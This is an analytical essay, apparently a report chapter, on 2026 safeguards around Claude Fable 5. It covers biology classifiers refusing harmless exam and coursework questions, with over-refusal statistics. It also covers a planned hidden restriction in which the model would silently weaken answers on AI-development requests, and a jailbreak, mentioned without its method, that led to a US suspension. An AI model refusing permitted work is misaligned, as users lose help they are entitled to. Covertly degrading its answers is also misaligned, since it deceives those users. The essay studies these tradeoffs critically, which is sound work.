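|---|---|
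| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |
| Computer security | 0 |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes, and another was about how long muscles take to restore a chemical after intense exercise. The testers had asked for answers of a single letter, which could hardly help anyone make a weapon. The classifier seems to have reacted to the subject of the questions rather than to any danger in the answers.

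The sample is too small to show that Anthropic was stricter about school biology than about virology. A gap as large as 15 against 11 would occur by chance about one time in ten, and the testers used the first 15 questions in each subject instead of a random selection. The test does show that the classifier barely distinguished coursework from the research Anthropic was worried about.

Other measurements produced very different figures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, collected several from organisations that test models professionally.

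| Source of the figure | What it counts | Share blocked or diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sessions with at least one fallback | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks from a set of ten general tests | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* | Exam questions, half of them in biology, chemistry or medicine | 36% |
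| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

All of these can be true at once, because they count different things. If the other classifiers catch nothing, the overall share is

share of requests on restricted topics × share of those requests that the classifier blocks

In the MMLU test, 60 of the 120 questions concerned biology, chemistry or medicine, and Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of those 60.

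50% × 72% = 36%

Now suppose that only 3% of ordinary sessions involve biology or chemistry, and that the classifier blocks every one.

3% × 100% = 3%

Anthropic's report that more than 95% of sessions had no fallback could be true even if a biology teacher met the block in every lesson. If nearly every biology session fell back, biology cannot have made up much more than 5% of sessions. Anthropic published the figure on launch day, so the data must have come from people who used the model before its general release. They may have asked about biology more or less often than the public did.

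Vals AI's results also show how much the fallback helped on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, the score was 93.18%. When Vals AI counted refusals as wrong answers, the score fell to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. The difference of nearly 38 percentage points comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right. On exam questions like these, the fallback made up for most of the block's effect, but a developer who had not turned it on would have lost correct answers to more than a third of the questions.

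The same change in scoring lowered the result on Vals AI's overall index of economically useful tasks only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. The block therefore barely affected most kinds of work but severely hampered a few.

Opus 4.8 could also refuse harmless biology questions. Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *BioFirewall*, asked several models whether protein sequences were hazardous. Opus 4.8 gave no verdict on 18 of 100 harmless sequences, and Sonnet 5, another Claude model, gave none on 37. Opus 4.8 gave no verdict on 71 of 100 safe stand-ins for toxins, so it distinguished somewhat between the two groups.

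Mahaboob Ali and colleagues made each request only once, and the same model may answer differently the next time. They did not test Fable 5, but Opus 4.8 was its fallback at launch, so both models might have refused a scientist who submitted a harmless protein sequence. The fallback was probably less dependable for laboratory work than its perfect score on exam questions suggests.

### Launching with a broad block instead of waiting

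Anthropic argues that without the block, it would have had to withhold Fable 5 from everyone for "weeks or months" while it improved the safeguards. A delay would have kept Fable 5 from everybody else without helping biologists much, since they would have gone on using Opus 4.8, the model the fallback gave them. If fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback, a delay would have affected at least 20 times as many sessions as all the classifiers together.

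This comparison leaves out the safety benefit of waiting. A model that nobody outside the company can use is much harder to misuse than a public one behind a classifier, which people can try to jailbreak. Anthropic described the remaining risk of catastrophe from known weapons as low but "still not negligible". The company also had commercial reasons to hurry. The launch came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

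Anthropic's estimate of the delay was realistic, though. The company announced the better classifier on 7 August, 59 days after the launch, and a government order kept Fable 5 offline for part of that time. Launching with a broad block therefore seems reasonable for people who used the apps, because the fallback left them about as well off as a delay would have.

The block was harder on people who relied on Fable 5 for long tasks. When the testers ran the MMLU test through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, a block produced an error message instead of a fallback. They warned that one such error could stop a job involving several AI agents. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, users also reported that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and sometimes ended a session partway through a task. If Anthropic had delayed the release, these users could have run their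 tasks on Opus 4.8 without interruption.

### The August revision

To narrow the block, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution and described harmless uses in much more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then prepared new training examples, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally blocked harmful requests and dual-use research.

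In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Users could expect Fable 5 to answer far more questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework, and healthcare professionals could expect more help with clinical tasks. Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use the model for their work, because it still handed virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. The safety margin also still covered some very low-risk questions.

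The size of the reduction gives a rough idea of how imprecise the first classifier was. If the test traffic resembled real use and the new classifier rarely misses anything it should block, at least 85% of the original biology fallbacks involved requests that Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer two months later. Many of the remaining requests, which Anthropic still wanted to block, probably came from legitimate researchers.

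Total fallbacks fell by a smaller share than biology fallbacks because the revision did not address the other classifiers. How far the total fell in each product depends on what people use it for. If biology caused half of all fallbacks in one product and a tenth in another, the same update would cut the totals by 42.5% and 8.5%. Someone who mainly writes code might have noticed little change.

Anthropic gave no comparable figure for harmful requests that the new classifier misses, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from more accurate classification and how much from accepting more risk. The fall in fallbacks is not enough to separate the two. Suppose, for example, that users send 10,000 biology requests, 20 of them harmful, and the original classifier blocks 9,900.

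| Classifier | Requests blocked | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9,900 | 20 | 0 | 0.2% |
| Revised, no loss of safety | 1,485 | 20 | 0 | 1.3% |
| Revised, some loss of safety | 1,485 | 15 | 5 | 1.0% |

Both revised versions trigger 85% fewer fallbacks and are several times more precise. One catches every harmful request, but the other misses five, a quarter of the total. Because Anthropic fears a catastrophe in this field, those five could matter more than the 8,410 harmless requests that the same version also lets through.

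Anthropic may have good reason to keep an exact miss rate private, since attackers could use it to judge their chances, but it could still let an outside evaluator check the figure. The rate is hard to measure because real attacks are rare and successful ones may go unnoticed, so testers would have to write harmful requests themselves and count how many get through. Anthropic also has real requests to review, because it keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find new attacks and reduce false positives.

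In September, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. This is evidence that the danger is not purely hypothetical. The cases show that Anthropic catches some suspicious users, but they don't show how many it misses.

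### Access for verified scientists

A better classifier cannot distinguish between two people who send the same request for different purposes, so Anthropic needs to know who is asking. At launch it planned a trusted access programme that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for a small number of researchers but keep the cybersecurity ones. This is an allowlist, much like the one O'Brien and colleagues advise operators to prepare before they restrict a model.

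Anthropic had an allowlist ready for cybersecurity but not for biology. Its existing security partners could move to Mythos 5, the version of the model without the cybersecurity safeguards, on launch day. Anthropic was setting up the biology programme with the US government and had said that some biologists would be able to join "in the coming weeks". Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* announced on 27 August, 11 weeks after the launch, that the first participants had enrolled.

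The same announcement offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted places on Claude subscriptions. Researchers in biology and chemistry, who perhaps had the most to gain from Fable 5, were eligible too, but they were still limited to Opus models for professional work.

By November, Anthropic was taking applications through its Life Sciences Verification Program. Approved professionals get versions of the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, they can get the newest Mythos model, which is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2.

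That page also gives a limited indication of how much the remaining safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The gap is small, but the test covers more than biology. Anthropic reports a protein design score for Mythos 5.2 but not for Fable 5.2.

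OpenAI has a comparable scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, and acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. It accepts only selected institutions that already have service agreements with it, and it considers their biosafety and security controls. These rules probably suit a large drug company better than a student or a small laboratory.

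Verification also cannot prove that someone means well. The people Anthropic reported blocking in September were scientists, and some of them might have passed an identity check. Such a programme therefore still needs some monitoring of what its members do.

### The hidden limits on AI development

Fable 5 also launched with a restriction that users could not see. It applied to requests for help building frontier language models, such as designing specialised chips or the systems that train the models. Anthropic worried that Fable 5 would speed up other developers, who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards.

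According to the original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would keep answering rather than switch to another model, but less effectively, because Anthropic would alter the prompt, adjust the model's internal activity or apply a small amount of extra training. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

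Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model in an underhand way. Willison disliked the idea of a model that silently corrupts its answers in order to slow down research. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, feared the limits would hamper people developing AI for research on cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

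Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried, which would increase its power over them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

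Anthropic backed down on the secrecy the next day, when a spokesperson told Goldman that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. By 11 June, Anthropic had changed the system card to describe a visible fallback to an Opus model. This addressed Lambert and Willison's complaint but not Howard's, because Anthropic kept the restriction and continued to use its own models for AI research.

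Hiding a safeguard can make it harder to get around. An attacker who sees a block knows to reword the request and try again, and each attempt reveals a little more about where the boundary is. Someone who gets a weak answer may never realise there is a boundary. If Anthropic makes the block visible, it may need a wider safety margin to get the same protection. When it announced the change, the company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

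But secrecy also makes each false positive more harmful. Without a notice, users don't know to switch to another model, and may spend days trying to make a deliberately poor answer work or build something on top of it. They also have no reason to complain about a false positive they don't know about, so the operator loses a useful source of evidence about its mistakes.

A hidden safeguard also harms users whose answers it leaves unchanged. Suppose Fable 5 receives 1,000,000 requests and deliberately weakens 0.03% of the answers, or 300, while 1% of the rest, or 9,997, are poor for ordinary reasons. A user who receives any of these 10,297 poor answers cannot tell whether it was weakened deliberately. If the safeguard were visible, the 300 affected users would know that they had met a restriction, and nobody else would need to wonder.

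Most of those users would have no reason to suspect anything, since the limits covered only AI development. But for people in that field, even a small chance of sabotage could make the model unsuitable for experiments. If a new training method failed, they would have to ask whether the method was bad or Fable 5 had quietly weakened the code. Companies that compare models would face the same problem. They could separate Opus 4.8's answers from Fable 5's by searching the logs for fallbacks, but a hidden restriction would leave no such record.

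Critics learned about the hidden limits quickly because Anthropic disclosed them in a 319-page document on launch day. Without that disclosure, users would probably have taken much longer to notice them, as they did with Google's silent block on searches for apes.

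## Two government orders that shut off a whole model: ChatGPT in Italy and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic chose how much biology Claude Fable 5 would refuse, but it shut off the whole model because of a government order. On 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release, the US government ordered the company to keep all foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it cut off everyone. A similar shutdown happened in Italy in 2023, when the data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT to the whole country.

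Each government targeted something narrower than the whole model, but the company couldn't switch off that part separately. The Italian case is also unusually useful for measuring the harm from a shutdown, because economists could compare people in Italy with people in neighbouring countries, who kept ChatGPT.

### The privacy order that closed ChatGPT to Italy

On 20 March 2023 OpenAI discovered a bug that had let some ChatGPT users see other people's chat histories and personal information during a nine-hour window. Italy's data protection authority soon concluded that the company was violating Italian and European privacy law. It issued its order on 30 March, according to *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). The order required OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy and to report within 20 days what it had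 done. The company risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide sales.

The authority also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a massive scale to train its models, according to *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024).

A chatbot has to process whatever its users type, which often includes personal details, so OpenAI could hardly obey the order and keep ChatGPT running in Italy. On 31 March it blocked Italian internet addresses. The block stopped people from asking for recipes as well as from discussing their health, but people could get around it by disguising their location. It also could not remove personal data that OpenAI had already used in training.

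But the block did put pressure on OpenAI, which restored ChatGPT on 28 April, four weeks after the block began. By then it had added age checks to keep out children under 13 and a way for people to object to the use of their personal data in training. Both changes were much narrower than the block, and OpenAI seems to have made them only because the authority forced it to.

### What happened to Italian programmers

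Kreitmeir and Raschky, two economists at Monash University in Australia, studied what the sudden loss of ChatGPT did to programmers. They used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, because it records the time of every public action. Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in Italy with the change elsewhere over the same days:

Effect of the block = change in Italy − change in the comparison countries

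The comparison accounts for anything that affected all the countries equally, such as the approach of Easter. It is valid only if Italian programmers would have followed the same trend as the others without the block.

Kreitmeir and Raschky published the first version of their study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), while ChatGPT was still blocked in Italy. They compared 1,786 GitHub users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France, and reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days of the block, then recovered.

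That figure measures only one kind of output, releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download. It also covers only users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. On a typical day about 2.4% of those users published a release, and the block lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. The standard error that Kreitmeir and Raschky give is so large that the fall could plausibly have been anywhere from about 9% to 91%. They found no significant change in broader measures of these users' activity, or in any measure for users without an organisation. Over the next three working days, they found no significant effect at all.

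The 2024 paper replaced that version and reached a different conclusion. Kreitmeir and Raschky now studied 36,358 users and added Spain to the comparison countries. They compared the Monday to Thursday before the block with Monday to Thursday after it, and counted the days on which each user produced any output, such as saving new code or publishing a release. They separately measured how often users closed issues, which are reports of bugs and other outstanding tasks.

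| GitHub users | Days with any output | Estimated effect of the block | Days with an issue closed | Estimated effect of the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23.1% | +0.62 points | 1.42% | −0.45 points |
| Less experienced | 23.4% | +1.93 points | 0.89% | −0.17 points |
| Experienced | 22.9% | −0.79 points | 1.98% | −0.77 points |

For all users together, the effect on output was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate is consistent with anything from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 9% in the share of days with output. The new study doesn't report releases separately, so it doesn't directly contradict the old figure, but it makes a general collapse in Italian programming very unlikely.

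Less experienced users, whose accounts were created in 2017 or later, became slightly more productive without ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate the increase at about 10% for the first two working days, after which it shrank. Projects also accepted a larger share of the changes these users proposed, and this result held after the economists corrected for testing many outcomes at once. Experienced users produced about as much as before but closed fewer issues, which are often routine work.

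One explanation is that ChatGPT still wrote poor code in early 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a study in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and beginners may have spent more time fixing its code than it saved them. They also consider the possibility that ChatGPT distracted people. They cannot tell from their data whether either explanation is right, because GitHub does not record who used the chatbot.

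The economists tested their method on two periods without a block, the week before their study and the same pre-Easter week in 2022, and found no similar pattern. However, the results depend partly on how the economists account for existing trends. In a version without separate trends for Italy and the comparison countries, output among all users rises by a statistically significant 5%, and the fall in closed issues almost disappears. The gains among beginners are more dependable because they appear in both versions.

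Many Italians also got around the block, usually with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. According to the 2023 version, Italians' Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on a scale of 0 to 100 on the first working day, and by an average of 21 points over the week. Use of Tor, a network that hides a person's location, rose by about 9% among people connecting through its unlisted entry points but hardly changed among those using the ordinary ones.

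Employers often forbid such tools on work computers, so the block probably most affected people who followed the rules. Because some people could get around it, the studies understate what a complete block would have done. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, also kept working. Four days of data from public projects can show only the first reaction. Fable 5 is a far better programmer than ChatGPT was in 2023, so losing it would probably disrupt programmers' work much more.

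### Share prices and financial analysts

Bertomeu and colleagues tested whether the block affected the stock market. They expected it to do the most damage to companies whose employees do work that ChatGPT can help with, which they took to be those in information and in professional, scientific and technical services. They matched 228 Italian companies with 228 from the United Kingdom and the rest of the European Union in the same industry and of similar size and profitability.

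Over the four weeks, shares in the exposed Italian companies lost 8.7% relative to what the comparison predicted. Other ways of defining exposure gave losses of 6.8% to 9.2%. But a good part of this gap comes from a rise elsewhere. In the same weeks, exposed companies in the rest of Europe did 4.7 percentage points better than unexposed ones, so the difference within Italy was smaller:

−8.7 + 4.7 = −4.0 percentage points

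In a simple comparison of exposed and unexposed Italian companies, Bertomeu and colleagues found that the loss grew from 1.5% in the first three days to about 5.5% by the end of the block. It had not noticeably reversed two months after ChatGPT returned. They suggest that investors still feared further regulation. If so, the fall in share prices reflects the expected cost of future rules as well as the cost of the block. A share price reflects many years of profits, and four weeks without a chatbot could hardly remove 9% of those profits.

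Bertomeu and colleagues tried to rule out other causes. Exposed Italian companies' share prices did not fall in the same way when the ratings agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italy in August 2022, and comparing Italy only with the United Kingdom gave similar results. They found no significant change in the Italian market as a whole. The calculation also gives large companies more weight, so bad news at a few of them could have strongly affected the result.

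Their comparison of financial analysts is more convincing. Analysts forecast companies' profits, and those who cover the same company often work in different countries. Bertomeu and colleagues used phone numbers to work out where 177 analysts were based, then compared those in Italy with those abroad who covered the same Italian company. Any news about the company would affect both groups, but only the analysts in Italy had lost access to ChatGPT.

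During the block, analysts in Italy became 10.9% less likely to issue a forecast, relative to their foreign colleagues. The number of forecasts per analyst fell by 0.14 a month. The published version of the study, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), also used software that detects AI-written text and found less of it in the work of analysts in Italy. Forecasts became less accurate. The number of forecasts fell more among analysts whose earlier reports had looked more like AI writing, as one would expect if the loss of ChatGPT was the cause.

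The gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell Italian shares also widened by about one and a half standard deviations, which is surprisingly large for the loss of one chatbot. It widened less for companies with more foreign investors, who could still use ChatGPT. These comparisons are between the whole block and the three months before it, so they don't show whether analysts and investors adapted within days, as many programmers seem to have done.

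Between them, the studies found a modest loss in some skilled work and a possible gain for inexperienced programmers. Neither measured the privacy benefit, or how much the block hurt students, small private companies and people who used ChatGPT at home.

### The US order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic received the US order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. The Department of Commerce had placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the order barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. A person close to Anthropic told the Financial Times that the company had 90 minutes to comply (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*,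 carried by The Irish Times).

OpenAI had been able to block Italy because an internet address usually shows which country a device is in, but it doesn't show the user's nationality. Sorting users by address would misclassify a French student in Boston and an American tourist in Paris. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Its older models stayed available.

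| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected security partners |
| 12 June | The government issues its order, and Anthropic suspends both models |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Fable 5 was therefore available for only about three of its first 22 days.

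Even a company that knew every customer's nationality would have struggled to follow the order, because technology and security teams often include foreign staff. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, warned that restricting those staff could "fracture teams" and push people towards less transparent workarounds, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

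### The government's case

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and used it to make the model identify weaknesses in software. In one instance Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then discussed it with US officials on the day of the order, though The Irish Times reports that his concerns were about advanced models in general.

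The government had reason to take any such report seriously. Anthropic says Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. When someone shows that the safeguards can fail, officials cannot know within an hour whether the failure exposes a few of those abilities or all of them.

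David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, also accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the problem. Amazon had shared its findings with Anthropic first, so the company may have had some chance to act before the order. But the person close to Anthropic said the government had not given it detailed concerns beforehand, and it is unclear whether anyone had asked for a specific fix. After the suspension, a US official said that patching the jailbreak could end the dispute, which is roughly what happened.

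Officials were reportedly also worried about access linked to China. That would help explain why the order concerned nationality, which otherwise has little to do with a jailbreak, because an American criminal could use the same prompts as a foreign one. But if officials were worried about a particular group of foreign users, the government could have named the group, and Anthropic could have looked for its accounts.

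When the order came, the Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two were fighting over this in court. The administration said the order was unrelated to that political dispute, but the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly linked them and wrote that events kept proving the Pentagon right to have thrown the company out. His post does not show why the Department of Commerce acted, but it gives some reason to doubt the official explanation.

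### Anthropic's case

Anthropic mainly argued that the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. The company gave the same problems to other models and found that many less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic names, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the code that exploited one of the vulnerabilities.

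If these tests are right, suspending Fable 5 did not deprive anyone of the ability described in the Amazon report. A user in China could use Kimi, and anyone else could use GPT-5.5, which the government did not restrict. Anthropic added that no developer can make a model impossible to jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

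Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former member of OpenAI's board, agreed that developers cannot fully fix jailbreaks and said the government should expect OpenAI's and Google's models to have similar capabilities. She told the Financial Times that export controls were "very poorly suited" to the purpose because they kept the models from allied governments that were supposed to be using them for cyber defence. People close to the matter also said that agencies within the Department of Commerce had tested Fable 5 and approved it for launch days earlier.

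Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result of its own tests. The tests showed that the reported weaknesses were easy to find, but not that the same prompts couldn't uncover harder ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but proving this would require many more attempts than the Amazon report contained.

This uncertainty could justify suspending the model for a few days, but it is a weaker reason for a suspension of nearly three weeks. Anthropic said on the first evening that other public models could find the same weaknesses, and the government could have checked this quickly by giving those models the same code.

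The government could also have asked for a narrower temporary measure. Anthropic was already sending almost all biology questions to Opus 4.8, and it could presumably have done the same with requests to examine code for weaknesses. Some dangerous requests look like ordinary programming, so Anthropic would have had to reroute a good deal of harmless coding too. But people could have kept using Fable 5 for law, writing or mathematics while Anthropic worked on a better safeguard.

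### What customers and cyber defenders lost

More than a hundred executives from technology and security companies, including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government on 14 June to lift the ban. They complained in a letter that it had "taken the best models away from defenders" and that no real risk justified it. Anthropic had opened its Mythos models to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, and many were using them to find flaws in their own systems and test new defences. According to Bloomberg Government, Gloster feared the halt would leave defenders less time to prepare before attackers made full use of similar AI.

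This harm is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it. An estimate would need to include how many weaknesses the organisations would have found during the suspension, how many they found anyway with other tools, and whether attackers used any of the rest. The executives' companies also had a commercial interest in getting the models back.

Several things limited the damage. The public had used Fable 5 for only three days, so few people could have come to depend on it, and users could return to Opus 4.8. The order did not name Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic's security partners had used before Mythos 5, so some partners may have been able to go back to it. US officials and company executives said the Pentagon and other agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models.

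The suspension may have had a longer-lasting effect on trust. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing before the launch but still received 90 minutes' notice. An unnamed legal expert told Bloomberg Government that other developers might now see little reason to cooperate voluntarily. Anthropic itself continued to cooperate, promising the government earlier access to its models and more of its staff's time.

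### The classifier that ended the suspension

Anthropic worked with the government on a new safety classifier that detects the technique in the Amazon report and blocks it in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the information that occasionally gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that the researchers considered both versions extraordinarily strong.

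Security experts had expected such a fix to take weeks, with no guarantee against new jailbreaks. Anthropic needed about two and a half weeks. The 99% figure applies only to the one technique, and someone who knows it is blocked can look for another.

Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag routine coding and debugging more often than before, but did not say how much more. Even a small increase could affect many people, because nearly all coding requests are harmless. If the classifier wrongly flagged one more in every 200 harmless requests, it would divert another 5,000 out of every million.

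After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a detailed account of what its cybersecurity classifiers were supposed to block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual-use | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits a weakness | Block until Anthropic has better ways to identify trustworthy users |
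| Low-risk dual-use | Finding weaknesses that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, analysing logs, responding to an attack | Allow |

The classifier had failed to stop the Amazon researchers, but according to Anthropic, what they reached was in the low-risk category, some of which the company blocks only as a precaution.

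The table also helps identify false positives. Shortly after the June launch, Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5's safeguards had rerouted routine work on detecting attacks, responding to them and examining the evidence. At least some of this work is on Anthropic's list of benign uses, so by the company's own definition the safeguards were making mistakes even before the July classifier made them stricter.

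The remedy is also odd because when the new classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same weaknesses and write the same code. A person who used the Amazon technique might therefore still get a similar answer. The classifier protects against requests that Opus 4.8 cannot handle, but according to Anthropic's own evidence, the Amazon researchers had not found any.

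The new classifier did very little to protect against the reported jailbreak. Its main benefit was that it led the government to lift the order. That made it well worth having, since interrupting some coding work is a much smaller loss than shutting off the whole model.

### Fewer interruptions from September

Some users thought Fable 5 had become less intelligent when it came back in July. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a post on a software developer's blog (paddo, 2026), an outside benchmarking company soon found that the model had not changed, but that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had said it would notify users when it blocked a request, but evidently some still blamed the model.

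Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September with revised safeguards. Some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Joseph Perla, who founded a company that directs customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that its users had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. Anthropic therefore had both commercial and technical reasons to reduce them.

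It is unclear whether the 60% reduction is measured from the June launch or from the July classifier, and the size of the improvement depends on which. For example, if a group of users met 100 interventions at launch and 150 after the July classifier, a 60% reduction would leave 40 if measured from June and 60 if measured from July. In the second case, part of the improvement would only undo what the government dispute had added. The system card for Fable 5.1 confirms that the new safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, though Anthropic adds that they still trigger more often than Opus 5's.

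The remaining false positives hurt performance on some kinds of work. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again the same model with different safeguards, on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower. paddo notes that Anthropic attributed the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards, even though the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

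That is roughly one task in 20. The safeguards probably intervened in more tasks than this, because the fallback model would have completed some of the diverted ones without changing the score. Terminal-Bench consists of long technical jobs, so people who use Claude for ordinary conversation would see far fewer interventions.

According to paddo, the same system card shows that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model, which receives blocked requests. This suggests that the classifiers do keep attackers away from Fable 5.1 itself. It also means that an operator has to consider the fallback's safety as well as its usefulness to people whose harmless requests end up there.

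Anthropic narrowed the safeguards again in November. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor, and the company says its protection is just as strong (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The 60% and 55% reductions count different things, so they can't be multiplied to get the total improvement since the summer. Still, they suggest that much of what Anthropic blocked in July was unnecessary, or at least that the company later found more precise ways to get similar protection.

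### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of an agreed way to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. It began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has five levels, from CJS-0 for a finding that poses no real danger to CJS-4 for a critical one. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

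Assessors grade a jailbreak by adding up its scores on four axes. Anthropic gives enough detail to suggest how the Amazon finding would score on each.

| Axis | What assessors ask | Likely result for the Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Zero, if Anthropic's tests are right |
| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks does it work on? | Probably above zero, because it revealed several weaknesses |
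| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Unclear |
| Discoverability | How easily can attackers learn the technique? | Probably low at first, because Amazon reported it privately |

If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the assessment ends and the jailbreak is graded CJS-0, whatever its other qualities. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the finding that led to the suspension of both models would have received that grade.

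Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. A jailbreak that gets a model to find the same flaw today scores zero, because every security scanner already detects it and the attacker gains nothing.

Measuring the gain this way makes sense when deciding whether to withdraw one model, because a withdrawal achieves little if attackers can switch to another. But it could also excuse a general decline in safety. Suppose five companies' models can all help with the same moderately dangerous task. A jailbreak of any one would score zero because the other four are available. No company would have to act, even though attackers would be worse off if all five fixed the problem.

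Assessors cannot lower the final level, but they can raise it if they think the scores understate the danger, for example when a jailbreak has no quick fix or becomes worse when combined with another. This gives a cautious government some room to disagree, but two sides could accept the scale and still argue over the level.

Anthropic drafted the scale just after losing access to its best product for nearly three weeks, and the first axis closely matches its defence in that dispute. The government might reasonably want a different rule for models like Fable 5, where even a harmless jailbreak may be a sign of deeper faults in the safeguards.

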